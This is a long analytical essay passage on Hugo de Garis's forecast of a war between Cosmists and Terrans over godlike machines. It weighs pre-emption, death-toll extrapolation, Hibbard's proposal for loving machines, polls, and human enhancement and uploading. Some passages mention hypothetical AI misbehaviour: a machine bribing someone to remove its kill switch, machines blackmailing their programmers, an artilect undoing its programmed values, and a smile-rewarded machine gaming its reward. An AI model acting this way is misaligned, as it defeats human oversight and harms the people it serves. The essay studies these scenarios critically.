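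The Cosmists could propose to test each new model in the factory. De Garis has the Terrans answer that the test would be dangerous, since a machine of human intelligence might start improving itself while engineers were testing it. The Terrans could add that passing tests of friendliness doesn't prove that a machine bred to pass them is friendly. De Garis also doubts that off switches would work. When a correspondent suggested putting a bomb inside every artilect, he replied that people could destroy an intelligent network only by wrecking everything that relied on it. A clever machine that knew about its bomb would also have a strong reason to bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

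The Terrans have not shown that people could not know what an artilect wants, only that they could not follow its thoughts. Nobody can predict the individual moves of a champion chess program, but anyone can predict that it will win. Still, no one has a dependable method for finding out what an artilect wants. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, a book excerpt, the historian Michael Bess (2020) thought it unclear whether anyone will ever be able to guarantee in advance that such machines are stable and obedient. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish de Garis's stronger claim that any attempt to build in good behaviour is naive.

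The best Terran argument is that the Cosmists are selfish, because they would gamble with the lives of people who have said no. This argument needs no estimate of the danger. A person may be admirable for risking his own life for a dream, but he needs his neighbours' agreement to risk theirs. People do impose small risks on each other, for example by driving, but nearly everyone shares the benefits of roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. The Cosmists would be risking everyone's life for a benefit that might go entirely to the artilects. Even if a Cosmist is right that artilects are worth far more than people, he could have no good answer except that the benefit is too great for consent to matter, which fanatics have usually said about their own goals.

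In 1989 de Garis considered a distant planet for the Cosmists, where they would not endanger other people. He was right to doubt the idea, since artilects that can cross space could come back and easily overcome the Earth's defences. By 2001 he thought that other stars would be out of reach this century, so the Cosmists would get no further than the asteroids or the outer solar system. His Terrans now refuse to let them leave at all. They promise to spy on any colony, to jail or execute anyone who exceeds the legal limit on machine intelligence, and to "nuke" a colony that declares independence.

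### Why each side would want to strike first

In his 2008 paper, de Garis adds that timing would turn this hostility into a war. The Terrans know that they could never defeat an artilect, so they have to act before one exists. They can't be sure when that will be, and a late strike would be useless, so they plan to strike early. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves. This gives the Terrans another reason to strike soon, because the people collecting weapons are willing to risk human extinction. When the Cosmists see the Terrans organising, they conclude that they were right to arm. De Garis expects the Terrans to seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgists by the million, and the Cosmists to hit back at once.

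In the book, de Garis describes a longer sequence of events leading to the same war. Terran vigilantes sabotage companies, and leading researchers hire bodyguards. Then there is a serious incident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of machines blackmailing its programmers. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a certain intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry refuse (de Garis suggests Japan), and the others impose an embargo on them until further accidents change their minds. Once every government is Terran, a few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They work on artilects and on weapons such as "nano-plagues", swarms of tiny machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten to annihilate each other. De Garis stresses that this is speculation,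 and says that the details don't matter much because most plausible scenarios end in gigadeath.

Whether striking first makes sense depends partly on how many people the Cosmists could kill in reply. Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that the Terrans could remove the danger by killing ten million Cosmists. Counting only lives, the strike would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. If the Cosmists' reply killed four billion people, the strike would have to lower that chance by more than a half. A Terran who also counted the generations that extinction would prevent would accept a smaller reduction in both cases, but the second strike would still need a much larger one than the first. De Garis's Terrans would have good reason to suspect that the Cosmists were armed, so they would be facing the second case. The Cosmists' weapons would give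 the Terrans a reason to hold back as well as a reason to hurry.

De Garis compares the Cosmists and Terrans to the Cold War powers, but he doesn't dwell on the fact that those powers never fought each other directly. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one, but their government never did.

A defender of de Garis can point out that neither superpower expected to become invincible on a particular day, whereas the balance between Cosmists and Terrans would end as soon as an artilect worked. As that day approached, the threat of retaliation would deter people less and less if they thought they were about to die anyway. This is the most convincing part of the forecast, but it applies only where the Terrans cannot stop the work in any other way. In the book they control every government on Earth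 before the war begins, so they could close laboratories and arrest the staff. De Garis also thinks that a few hundred dedicated people could build an artilect, so killing millions of sympathisers would do little to prevent it. Pre-emption would be tempting mainly against a rival state or a remote colony. Inspectors could help a lot in those cases by letting each side know how close the other was, but de Garis's Terrans rely on spies.

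The forecast might also make the conflict worse, since anyone who believes that the Terrans must strike first has a reason to arm. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, complained on a mailing list in June 2000 that de Garis was "possibly worsening" the problem by setting up the conflict in advance in a "very cartoonish manner", though he credited de Garis with trying to think ahead. Moss (2000) quotes Sandberg in a reply, *Re: Hugo de Garis*, and objects only that he was too kind. De Garis admits in the book that he paints the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that most people probably have some of each in them. This makes such a war less likely, because people who feel torn tend to look for a compromise, and a war that kills billions needs a great many committed fighters.

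### Where the billions come from

De Garis estimates the death toll by extrapolating from three earlier wars. His graph shows one million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the curve to the late twenty-first century and arrives at billions, which he calls the characteristic toll of any major war at that time. He also cites the number of people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century, which he put at 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) and at about 300 million in 2008.

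He doesn't give an equation for the line. If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year, the result for a war in 2090 depends heavily on which points the line goes through:

| Wars that fix the line | With 50 million dead in the Second World War | With 100 million dead |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars and Second World War | 4 billion | 17 billion |
| First and Second World Wars | 7 billion | 570 billion |

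Two of these four figures are larger than any likely population of the Earth in 2090. The curve also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed about 20 million people or more. That is as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later, and including it would make the curve much flatter. The curve also leaves out the years since 1945. On the lowest of the four lines, a major war in 2000 would have killed about 260 million people, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly that many. At best, the line shows how deadly a major war would be if one happened, but not how likely one is.

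In 2018 the American computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed all 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, instead of only the worst ones. He found that the record was consistent with wars breaking out at a steady rate and varying enormously in size, with no trend up or down. In this pattern, wars that kill at least ten times as many people as a given threshold are a bit less than a third as common as wars that reach the threshold, so very large wars are less rare than people might expect. Clauset estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a very wide margin of error, which comes to roughly one chance in twenty per century.

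The comparison is loose, because Clauset counted only deaths in battle and de Garis includes civilians. It suggests that a gigadeath war is possible this century, but that the historical record gives no reason to treat that as the normal size for a major war. De Garis would have done better to rely on the weapons alone, since nuclear arsenals and engineered plagues could kill billions of people regardless of how many died in the Napoleonic Wars.

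### Gods or exterminators

De Garis presents the choice between Cosmism and Terranism as a dilemma. If humanity refuses to build artilects, it commits "deicide", and if it builds them, it gets a gigadeath war or extinction. In the 2001 essay he says the end of the human species would be "less significant" to him than the artilects never being born, and admits that this view is monstrous in human terms. He also values one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings, a trillion times the figure in the book. The book's text dates from the same year, so he can't have meant either number very seriously. He is less certain in the book, where he asks himself whether he would go on if he knew his work would kill billions. His "cold Cosmist side" would, but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive, and he doesn't settle the question.

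A Cosmist could drop the word "deicide" and still claim that refusing to build an artilect wrongs someone. Most people would disagree, because a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been very happy. Yet most people also think it is wrong to conceive a child who is certain to suffer terribly, and it is hard to explain why possible misery should count when possible happiness doesn't.

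Some philosophers conclude that happiness must count too. They say that a world without the happy child is worse, even though nobody in it has a complaint. If they are right, the absence of artilects could be a loss, but so would human extinction, because humanity's future generations would never be born. And artilects would count in this way only if their lives were good for them, which de Garis has not shown.

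One of de Garis's correspondents proposed sitting every advanced machine in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself. "Deicide" would be the right word for this. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would consider it murder, and if the machine were conscious they would have a point. But this is a reason not to build artilects, because once a conscious one exists, the Terrans may have to choose between its life and their own safety.

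The other side of the dilemma, that building artilects leads to catastrophe, is less certain than de Garis makes it sound. In the essay he sees "no way out" of the war, but in the book he lists eight. The Terrans might crush the Cosmists quickly, the artilects might ignore humanity, Cosmism might die out, or everyone might become a Cyborgist. A Cosmist colony might perish in space, or its artilects might leave the solar system, die out, or be defeated by stronger artilects from elsewhere. He judges each improbable, though he feels that the artilects' leaving "might just be the one that happens". But eight small chances can add up to a large one. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 57 per cent. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, but de Garis can't show that war is nearly certain by dismissing the alternatives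 one at a time.

His list also leaves out a delay, a convincing demonstration of safety, and a limit that the major powers keep, which are the outcomes governments would be most likely to try for. He omits them because he treats the decision as binary, but his own views don't require that. In 1990 he imagined a ban "or at least a moratorium" and asked whether it should last forever, so he evidently thought it might be temporary.

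Cosmists have less reason to be impatient than anyone. Their artilects could be immortal, and a delay of a thousand years is less than a ten-millionth of the universe's age of about 14 billion years. Someone who took the cosmic view should accept that delay for even a slightly better chance of a good outcome. A mortal Cosmist who wants to see an artilect before he dies does have a reason to hurry, but other people needn't risk their lives for that. A Cosmist might fairly worry that a temporary ban would become permanent, or that humanity would destroy itself in the meantime. If so, he should work to make human civilisation more secure.

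Proof of safety is a harder condition to meet, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that nobody can meet it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that to control a superintelligence permanently, people would have to write the most complex software in history without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more, with no second chance. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in the same series that the risks are manageable because engineers will develop AI gradually and build countermeasures as they go. If Yampolskiy is right, a Terran who demands proof is demanding a permanent ban. A Terran might instead accept good evidence that artilects would add little to humanity's existing risks, and some Cosmists would surely prefer looking for that evidence to fighting a war.

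De Garis doubts that any limit would hold. He argues that a country that obeyed it would lose its industry to one that didn't, and that if people could build artilects in their basements, governments could enforce the ban only by becoming police states. His objection depends mostly on whether artilects could be built in secret. Treaties on nuclear weapons work as well as they do partly because it takes a large plant to enrich uranium. In the 2020s the leading companies train their most powerful AI systems in data centres that are too big to hide, so the major powers could enforce a limit on such systems if they agreed on one. Enforcement would become harder if small groups could do the same work with methods that needed less computing power. A limit might therefore last only for some years or decades, but that could be long enough to learn whether artilects can be made safe.

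### Machines that love people

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought people should neither ban superintelligent machines nor accept whatever they might do. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposes that engineers build machines whose basic emotion is unconditional love for all human beings. He doesn't mention de Garis, but his proposal is a direct alternative to de Garis's dilemma.

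Hibbard would control the machines by shaping their goals rather than by giving them fixed rules. Rules are ambiguous, and he worries that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer does. A learning machine needs a signal to show which of its actions went well, as pleasure and pain do for animals. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines as the basic reward, so that those machines learned to do whatever makes people happy. Later they would add predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth. A machine that tried to maximise average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so Hibbard takes as his model a mother who values each of her children. He also wants the machines to have no interests of their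 own, because people couldn't tell when those interests had affected a machine's decisions.

A smile is only a sign of happiness, so a machine rewarded for smiling faces might learn to drug people or to produce smiles in some other way that nobody wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used Hibbard's article as an example of a technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answers that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, the general idea of learning from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard may be right about that, but the correction doesn't prevent a machine from producing smiles without happiness.

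De Garis also objected that random changes to an artilect's circuits would sooner or later alter its good behaviour, and that a clever enough artilect could undo what its programmers had done. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a machine that really loved people wouldn't want to stop loving them, just as a loving mother wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to her children.

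A point in de Garis's 1990 article supports Hibbard. Any machine, de Garis wrote, must have some top-level structures that are "givens", because there is nothing above them to judge them. So if love for humans were one of the givens, an artilect would judge each proposed change by that love, even a change to the givens themselves, and would reject any that weakened it. De Garis suspected that survival would be the only possible standard. That would be true if artilects changed by blind variation and competed with each other, because love would then last only if it helped them survive, but it need not be true if they chose their own changes. Hibbard's plan therefore works only if people can prevent the kind of evolution that de Garis expected artilects to undergo.

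Hibbard doubted that democracies would ban intelligent machines, because voters would be too tempted by wealth without work. He thought they would accept a law regulating the machines' values, since they already accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) calls for a broad political movement to bring this about. In *Comments 1 rebuttal*, his answer to a critic, he stresses that he is prescribing machines that value everyone's happiness, not predicting them.

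If it worked, Hibbard's proposal would give both camps most of what they want. His machines would love people without having to obey them, so they could be beyond human control and still count as artilects. A strict Cosmist might object that such a mind would waste its powers on one minor species. Hibbard's article closes with a message to the machines of the future, telling them he would have liked to meet them, hear their music and laugh at their jokes. He shares the Cosmists' awe of such machines but has the Terrans' priorities, a position de Garis doesn't name.

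### A show of hands

De Garis's evidence that humanity is evenly divided comes from votes at his own talks. He had expected about one listener in ten to be a Cosmist, but the Cosmist share was usually between 40 and 60 per cent. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

The voters had chosen to attend a lecture about godlike machines, and they had just heard de Garis, who builds artificial brains, describe those machines with great enthusiasm. He doesn't report how many people voted, or where. It is also easy to raise a hand for a machine that may be decades away. His forecast of the war doesn't rely on the votes, since he expects most people to side with the Terrans once the danger is close. Even if the public did split evenly, that would not make a war likely. British voters divided 52 to 48 over leaving the European Union, and Americans have disagreed bitterly about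 abortion for half a century, without either country going to war over it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults with a very different result. About 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in the result, and people answer such questions without much thought. But the poll let people choose to wait for proof, an option de Garis's audiences never had. The 64 per cent includes both people who would wait and people who would never build such machines, so it doesn't show how many are Terrans in the strict sense.

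In the same month the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. The conditional ban they sought does not match the Cosmist or the Terran position, though it is closer to the Terran one.

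### The forecast after twenty-five years

De Garis was right about much of the early part of his forecast. He expected talking machines to begin as toys, improve every year and make people uneasy, and he expected large profits to keep companies improving them. The United States and China compete over AI much as he thought they would. He also predicted that the people who build the machines would raise the alarm first, and employees of AI laboratories have since raised it, for example in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Engineers train today's systems instead of breeding them by mutation, but they still can't predict a system's behaviour from its structure, which is the similarity that matters to the Terrans.

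De Garis was wrong about what people would disagree over. In his forecast, the two sides mostly agree that artilects might kill everyone, and fight about whether building them is worth that risk. Koçak and colleagues tested something close to this when they used a group of language models to identify the reasoning in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Pessimists and optimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

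This evidence is about podcast guests, who are mostly not ordinary voters. They also often left their values unstated, so the software had to infer them. Still, an optimist like LeCun is not a Cosmist. He wants to build advanced AI because he thinks it won't exterminate anyone, and strong evidence that it would might change his mind. That makes a war less likely, although it doesn't guarantee agreement. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months, but their views hardly converged.

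De Garis's forecast of violence is difficult to test. He expected assassinations and sabotage from what he called the "frenetic fringe" well before any war, so an attack on an AI company or executive would fit an early stage of his forecast but would be weak evidence for the rest. Extremists have bombed abortion clinics and animal laboratories for decades, and those campaigns never grew into wars. Stronger evidence would be an armed organisation with wide public support, or a government threatening force against another country's AI programme.

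De Garis forecast the war for late this century, so nobody can say yet whether he was wrong. He wrote that it would not happen if only a few years passed between the first signs of real machine intelligence and an explosive rise beyond the human level, because the two camps would not have time to form, though artilects and people might still fight each other. He thought so fast a rise unlikely because he expected it to take decades, and in one chapter he guessed that even the first real achievements in building artificial brains were at least fifty years away. Machines that could talk fluently about almost any subject reached the public about twenty years later. By his reasoning, the faster AI improves, the less likely Cosmists and Terrans are to fight, and the more likely artilects are to arrive before anyone has decided whether to build them.

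## Enhancement and uploading as a way out of the conflict

Cyborgists reject the choice between building godlike AI and human survival because they think people could become artilects themselves. If everyone gradually added artilectual parts to their own brain, there would eventually be no humans for artilects to exterminate and no Terrans to start a war. De Garis recalls that movements in the late 1990s already advocated changing from human to cyborg to artilect. He thinks cyborgists mainly want to know what being an artilect is like, and also want to avoid the war.

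Medical implants make the idea seem less strange. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Roger Highfield of Britain's Science Museum Group wrote that millions of "primitive cyborgs" already live among us, with pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease. He thought a blend of human and machine deserved more attention than the usual picture of "us and them". Cyborgists, however, want to go beyond restoring lost functions, as a pacemaker does, and do things that no human body has ever done.

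To resolve the conflict, the proposal would have to meet three conditions. An enhanced person must still be the same person, or else artilects have replaced people, only more slowly. Enhanced people must keep pace with machines that have no human part, or somebody will still have to decide whether to allow those machines. And people who refuse enhancement must be safe, because their fear starts the war in de Garis's scenario.

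### Why de Garis thinks it would fail

De Garis calls the proposal naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He expects millions of people, perhaps billions, to stay as they are, some because the idea repels them and others because their countries can't afford it. He sees the same problem in genetic engineering. He predicts that some parents will want a child with an IQ of 220, more than 100 points above their own, and that parent and child would barely be able to talk to each other.

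The gap between enhanced people and everyone else depends on how fast the enhanced improve and how long the others wait, so cyborgists don't need everyone to change at exactly the same rate. If enhancement raised a person's abilities by 2 per cent a year, someone who started ten years late would be about 18 per cent behind. If it doubled them every year, the latecomer would be behind by a factor of 1,024. De Garis has the second case in mind, since he expects implants to improve as computers have. Cyborgists therefore have to choose between fast enhancement, which would divide humanity, and slow enhancement, which would avoid his objection but leave everyone behind any machine that improved quickly.

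De Garis next objects that little of the original mind would be left. A Cyborgist could add a few cubic centimetres of computing matter with hardly any enlargement of the skull. From his estimate of how fast such matter could compute, de Garis concludes that the brain would then do only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the thinking. The result would be much the same if the Cyborgist instead injected a single cubic millimetre, which then wired itself into the brain.

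De Garis's most vivid example is a mother who adds a piece of this matter the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. The baby will use only a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts, and she will never understand the rest. De Garis says that she has in effect "killed" her baby and is holding an "artilect in human disguise".

These figures assume heatless computers, which nobody can yet build. An implant inside a skull has to run cool. If it gave off one watt and erased a bit at every step, the laws of thermodynamics would limit it to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is still more than 30,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain, so his objection holds, though on a smaller scale.

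De Garis's inference that the baby has died, because its brain does only a small share of the processing, is less secure. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose much of it usually keep their memories and most of their character, though they move clumsily. An implant could likewise do an enormous amount of arithmetic for a person who still decided what to calculate. De Garis must also assume that the implant would have purposes of its own, as he does when he predicts that the artilect in the brain would soon feel frustrated by its human body and want to be free of it.

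The baby is also an odd test of survival, because it has almost no memories or character to lose. The mother seems wrong to decide, for a child who cannot refuse, that the two of them will never understand each other. An adult who added the parts to himself would be choosing for himself, which matters to cosmists like Goertzel, who counts choice among his basic values.

De Garis's remaining objection is that Terrans would fear disguised artilects even more than open ones. Terrans could locate a laboratory, but they couldn't recognize a cyborg neighbor by sight, so they would suspect everybody. In his 2008 paper, de Garis concludes that as cyborgs became more common in daily life, the Terrans would strike first sooner.

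Spy scares and witch trials suggest that de Garis is right about the suspicion, but he overlooks that the enhanced would be the Terrans' own children, doctors and colleagues. The Terrans could not bomb a city full of cyborgs without killing their own families. A Cosmist colony on an asteroid would be a much easier target. De Garis includes universal enhancement among his eight ways of avoiding the war, but admits that it is "harder to judge" than the others.

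### Whether the person survives

De Garis gave up the idea of becoming an artilect himself because so little of him would remain. Hans Moravec was more hopeful. In *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined a robot surgeon opening the skull of a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does, and gives the patient a button that switches between the two. When the patient can't notice any difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, the mind is running on a computer, and the patient has felt nothing happen. Moravec concluded that a person is a pattern and that the material carrying it doesn't matter.

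The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more careful account of what survival requires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that psychological links are what matter. A person at one time is directly linked to a person at another if, for instance, the later one remembers what the earlier one did or carries out the earlier one's intentions. Parfit called them strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these links as hold over a day in almost anybody's life. They are continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being four, but she is continuous with the girl she was because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

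Parfit argued that these relations are what matters in survival, whatever causes them. If he is right, Moravec's patient has lost nothing that matters in survival.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for gradual uploading in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If Dave remains the same person through each operation, then the Dave who consists entirely of circuits after a hundred months is the same person as the original.

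Chalmers had already argued in the 1990s that Dave's experience would not fade along the way. If it did, Dave would keep insisting that he saw bright red while he saw only pale pink. He would be wrong about his own mind even though his reasoning was sound, which Chalmers found very hard to believe.

Arguments by small steps can mislead, however. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Dave might come to an end gradually, with no particular month in which he died. The American philosopher John Searle described a patient who hears his own voice telling the doctors that all is well while his consciousness shrinks to nothing. Asking the patient would not settle the matter, because he would give the same answers whether Chalmers or Searle was right. The philosopher Eric Olson holds that a person is a living animal. On his view,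 Moravec's patient dies on the operating table, and the computer is only a very good imitation of him.

Even if Chalmers is right that a human mind could survive a change of material, his argument covers only replacements that do the same job as the original, and the Cyborgist wants the new parts to do far more. Parfit's account is more useful for that case. Adding something to a mind need not break any of the links he describes, since a person who suddenly knew all of chemistry would still have the same memories, friends and plans. The links break if the addition overrides the person's old intentions. They can also break slowly, if people who can edit their own desires make one small change after another until they no longer care about anything they once did.

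Growing up is similar in some ways. A four-year-old's interests disappear almost completely, and few parents mourn them. Slowly becoming an artilect might be no worse than that, if the later mind remembered the earlier one and still cared about some of the same people. So a person could probably survive enhancement if the new parts served that person's existing aims, however fast they computed.

### Whether enhanced people could keep up

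Ray Kurzweil believes that people will merge with their machines and so will never have to race against them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects microscopic robots to connect the outer layers of the brain to computers during the 2030s, and people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. But in a July 2006 lecture, he said that brain uploading comes after genetics, nanotechnology and "strong AI", meaning general artificial intelligence. If strong AI arrives first, then before uploading is possible, people with ordinary brains will have to decide whether to build it and how to make it safe.

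The biological part of a merged mind might also hold it back. Neurons are far slower than electronic circuits, so a merged mind that waits for them before each decision decides no faster than a person does. Otherwise the machine part decides first and the person finds out afterwards.

Something like this has already happened in chess. In the 2000s a strong human player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. The programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing.

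Moravec expected uploaded people to have the same trouble. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he compared a human mind among artificial ones to a diver in a heavy suit plodding among dolphins. He thought uploads could keep up only by replacing their inherited machinery with something more efficient, and that minds that did this thoroughly would hardly be human. De Garis gives a similar reason for building an artilect from scratch.

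### Brain interfaces and brain emulation in 2026

Current technology is nowhere near any of this. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first put its device into a patient in January 2024 and reported 21 trial participants two years later. The implant has about a thousand electrodes and lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about it. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose 256-electrode implant turned his attempts at speech into text. The system got 97.5 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech.

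These results have changed the patients' lives, but they restore lost abilities and have not made a healthy person more intelligent. Faster connections might not either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, talking or solving a puzzle, although their senses take in about a billion. If that limit lies in the brain, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused. To make people more intelligent, an enhancement would then have to do some of the thinking itself, which is the case that worries de Garis.

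Uploading would require an emulation of a particular person's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation. Both produce the same behaviour as a brain, but only an emulation does so through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

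Researchers now have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, for a few very small brains. The largest covers the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections, and correcting its errors took 33 person-years. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from this map. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, until signals from the fly's sugar sensors drove a feeding muscle's neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. When they compared the model with real flies, 91 per cent of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were correct.

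That is a remarkable result for a model with so little tuning, and suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a brain does. But the test covered only two simple behaviours. The model's neurons stay silent until researchers stimulate them, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change a brain's state. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the physician Max Schons, who led the report, points out that this virtual fly cannot fly, socialise, learn or sing.

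Mammal brains are much harder to map. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in which researchers have found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. By January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals out of those neurons. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large as this sample, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

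A group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed. The group guessed the wiring from a scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. This shows that computers can nearly handle a simulation the size of a human brain, but it gives almost no evidence about whether anyone can copy a mind.

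The missing data are harder to get than the computing power. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but modeling the strength and timing of their signals also requires recordings of their activity, and nobody has yet recorded every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, cover half of them for a few minutes.

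Estimates for a human emulation differ by several decades:

| Source | Human brain emulation |
|---|---|
| Schons, on optimistic assumptions | late 2040s, with 20 to 50 years of possible delay |
| Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle | "likely a few decades away" |
| Median answer in a survey of neuroscientists | around 2125 |

Schons's date also depends on someone first emulating a smaller brain. He estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that AI will speed the work up much, because chemistry limits how fast brain tissue can be handled.

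Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University and his colleagues. Most respondents agreed that memories have a physical basis that would persist in a preserved brain, but they disagreed about what it is. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that someone could recover long-term memories from such a brain. *How likely is brain preservation to work?* points out that the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. These are informed guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, and the disagreement among respondents is more informative than their average. Nikolai Fedorov's hope of restoring the dead from scattered matter would require much more optimism.

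Even if this work succeeds, it offers Cyborgists a poor way out for two reasons. First, Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulations would not be copies of any particular person. Such an emulation would be a new artificial mind, and building it would raise the question that Cyborgists hoped to avoid. Second, mapping a connectome means slicing up a dead brain. Nobody is developing Moravec's operation, in which the patient stays awake and can compare each new part with the old one. The nearest real procedure would kill the patient and then build a copy, and even people persuaded by Chalmers's case for gradual uploading may reasonably refuse that.

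### Making people more intelligent first

If machines are improving too fast for people to keep up, one response is to stop developing them and enhance people first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international halt to work on superintelligence, and suggest using the time to make some humans much more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve the problems that today's researchers can't. This proposal uses a Cyborgist method to serve Terran priorities, since enhanced people would decide whether superintelligence is ever safe enough to build.

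Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the same institute, favours changing the genes of embryos over implanting electronics. The weakest form of this already exists, in that couples using in vitro fertilisation can choose among their embryos by genetic score. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to raise a child's expected IQ by more than six points in this way.

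Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 11.5 IQ points if geneticists could read all the relevant variation. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available. Much larger gains would require selecting embryos over several generations in a laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which nobody can yet do in humans.

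The main practical objection is that enhancement would take too long. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, so even a successful programme would need a halt of about 25 years. If the halt failed after ten years, the children would still be at primary school. Supporters reply that they want the halt anyway, and that it would be easier to defend if governments knew what they were waiting for. That is a fair answer, but it makes the plan depend on the kind of lasting limit that de Garis thinks impossible.

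Others object to the aim of increasing intelligence. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that greater intelligence without better morals would be dangerous because small groups could more easily do enormous harm. Unusually intelligent people build most of today's AI, and some enhanced people might join them. Many geneticists also object to the methods. In May 2025 three international organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable changes to human genes, because nobody has shown that the changes are safe for the children born with them.

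Some people who worry about AI also oppose emulation research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against it even while accepting that an emulated human would be, in a sense, a "mostly-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning one whose goals largely agree with ours. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how such research could go wrong if scientists who understood some of the brain's methods used them in an artificial system long before they could copy a whole person. Work on flies already shows how this might start, because researchers have trained artificial networks based on the wiring of the fly's visual system to detect motion.

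### People who refuse

Even if enhancement worked and kept pace with the machines, some people would refuse it and have to live beside neighbours with vastly greater abilities. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* illustrates the danger by describing an uploaded human as both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Such a person would have human motives, but those include greed and contempt as well as love, and humans have often treated weaker peoples terribly.

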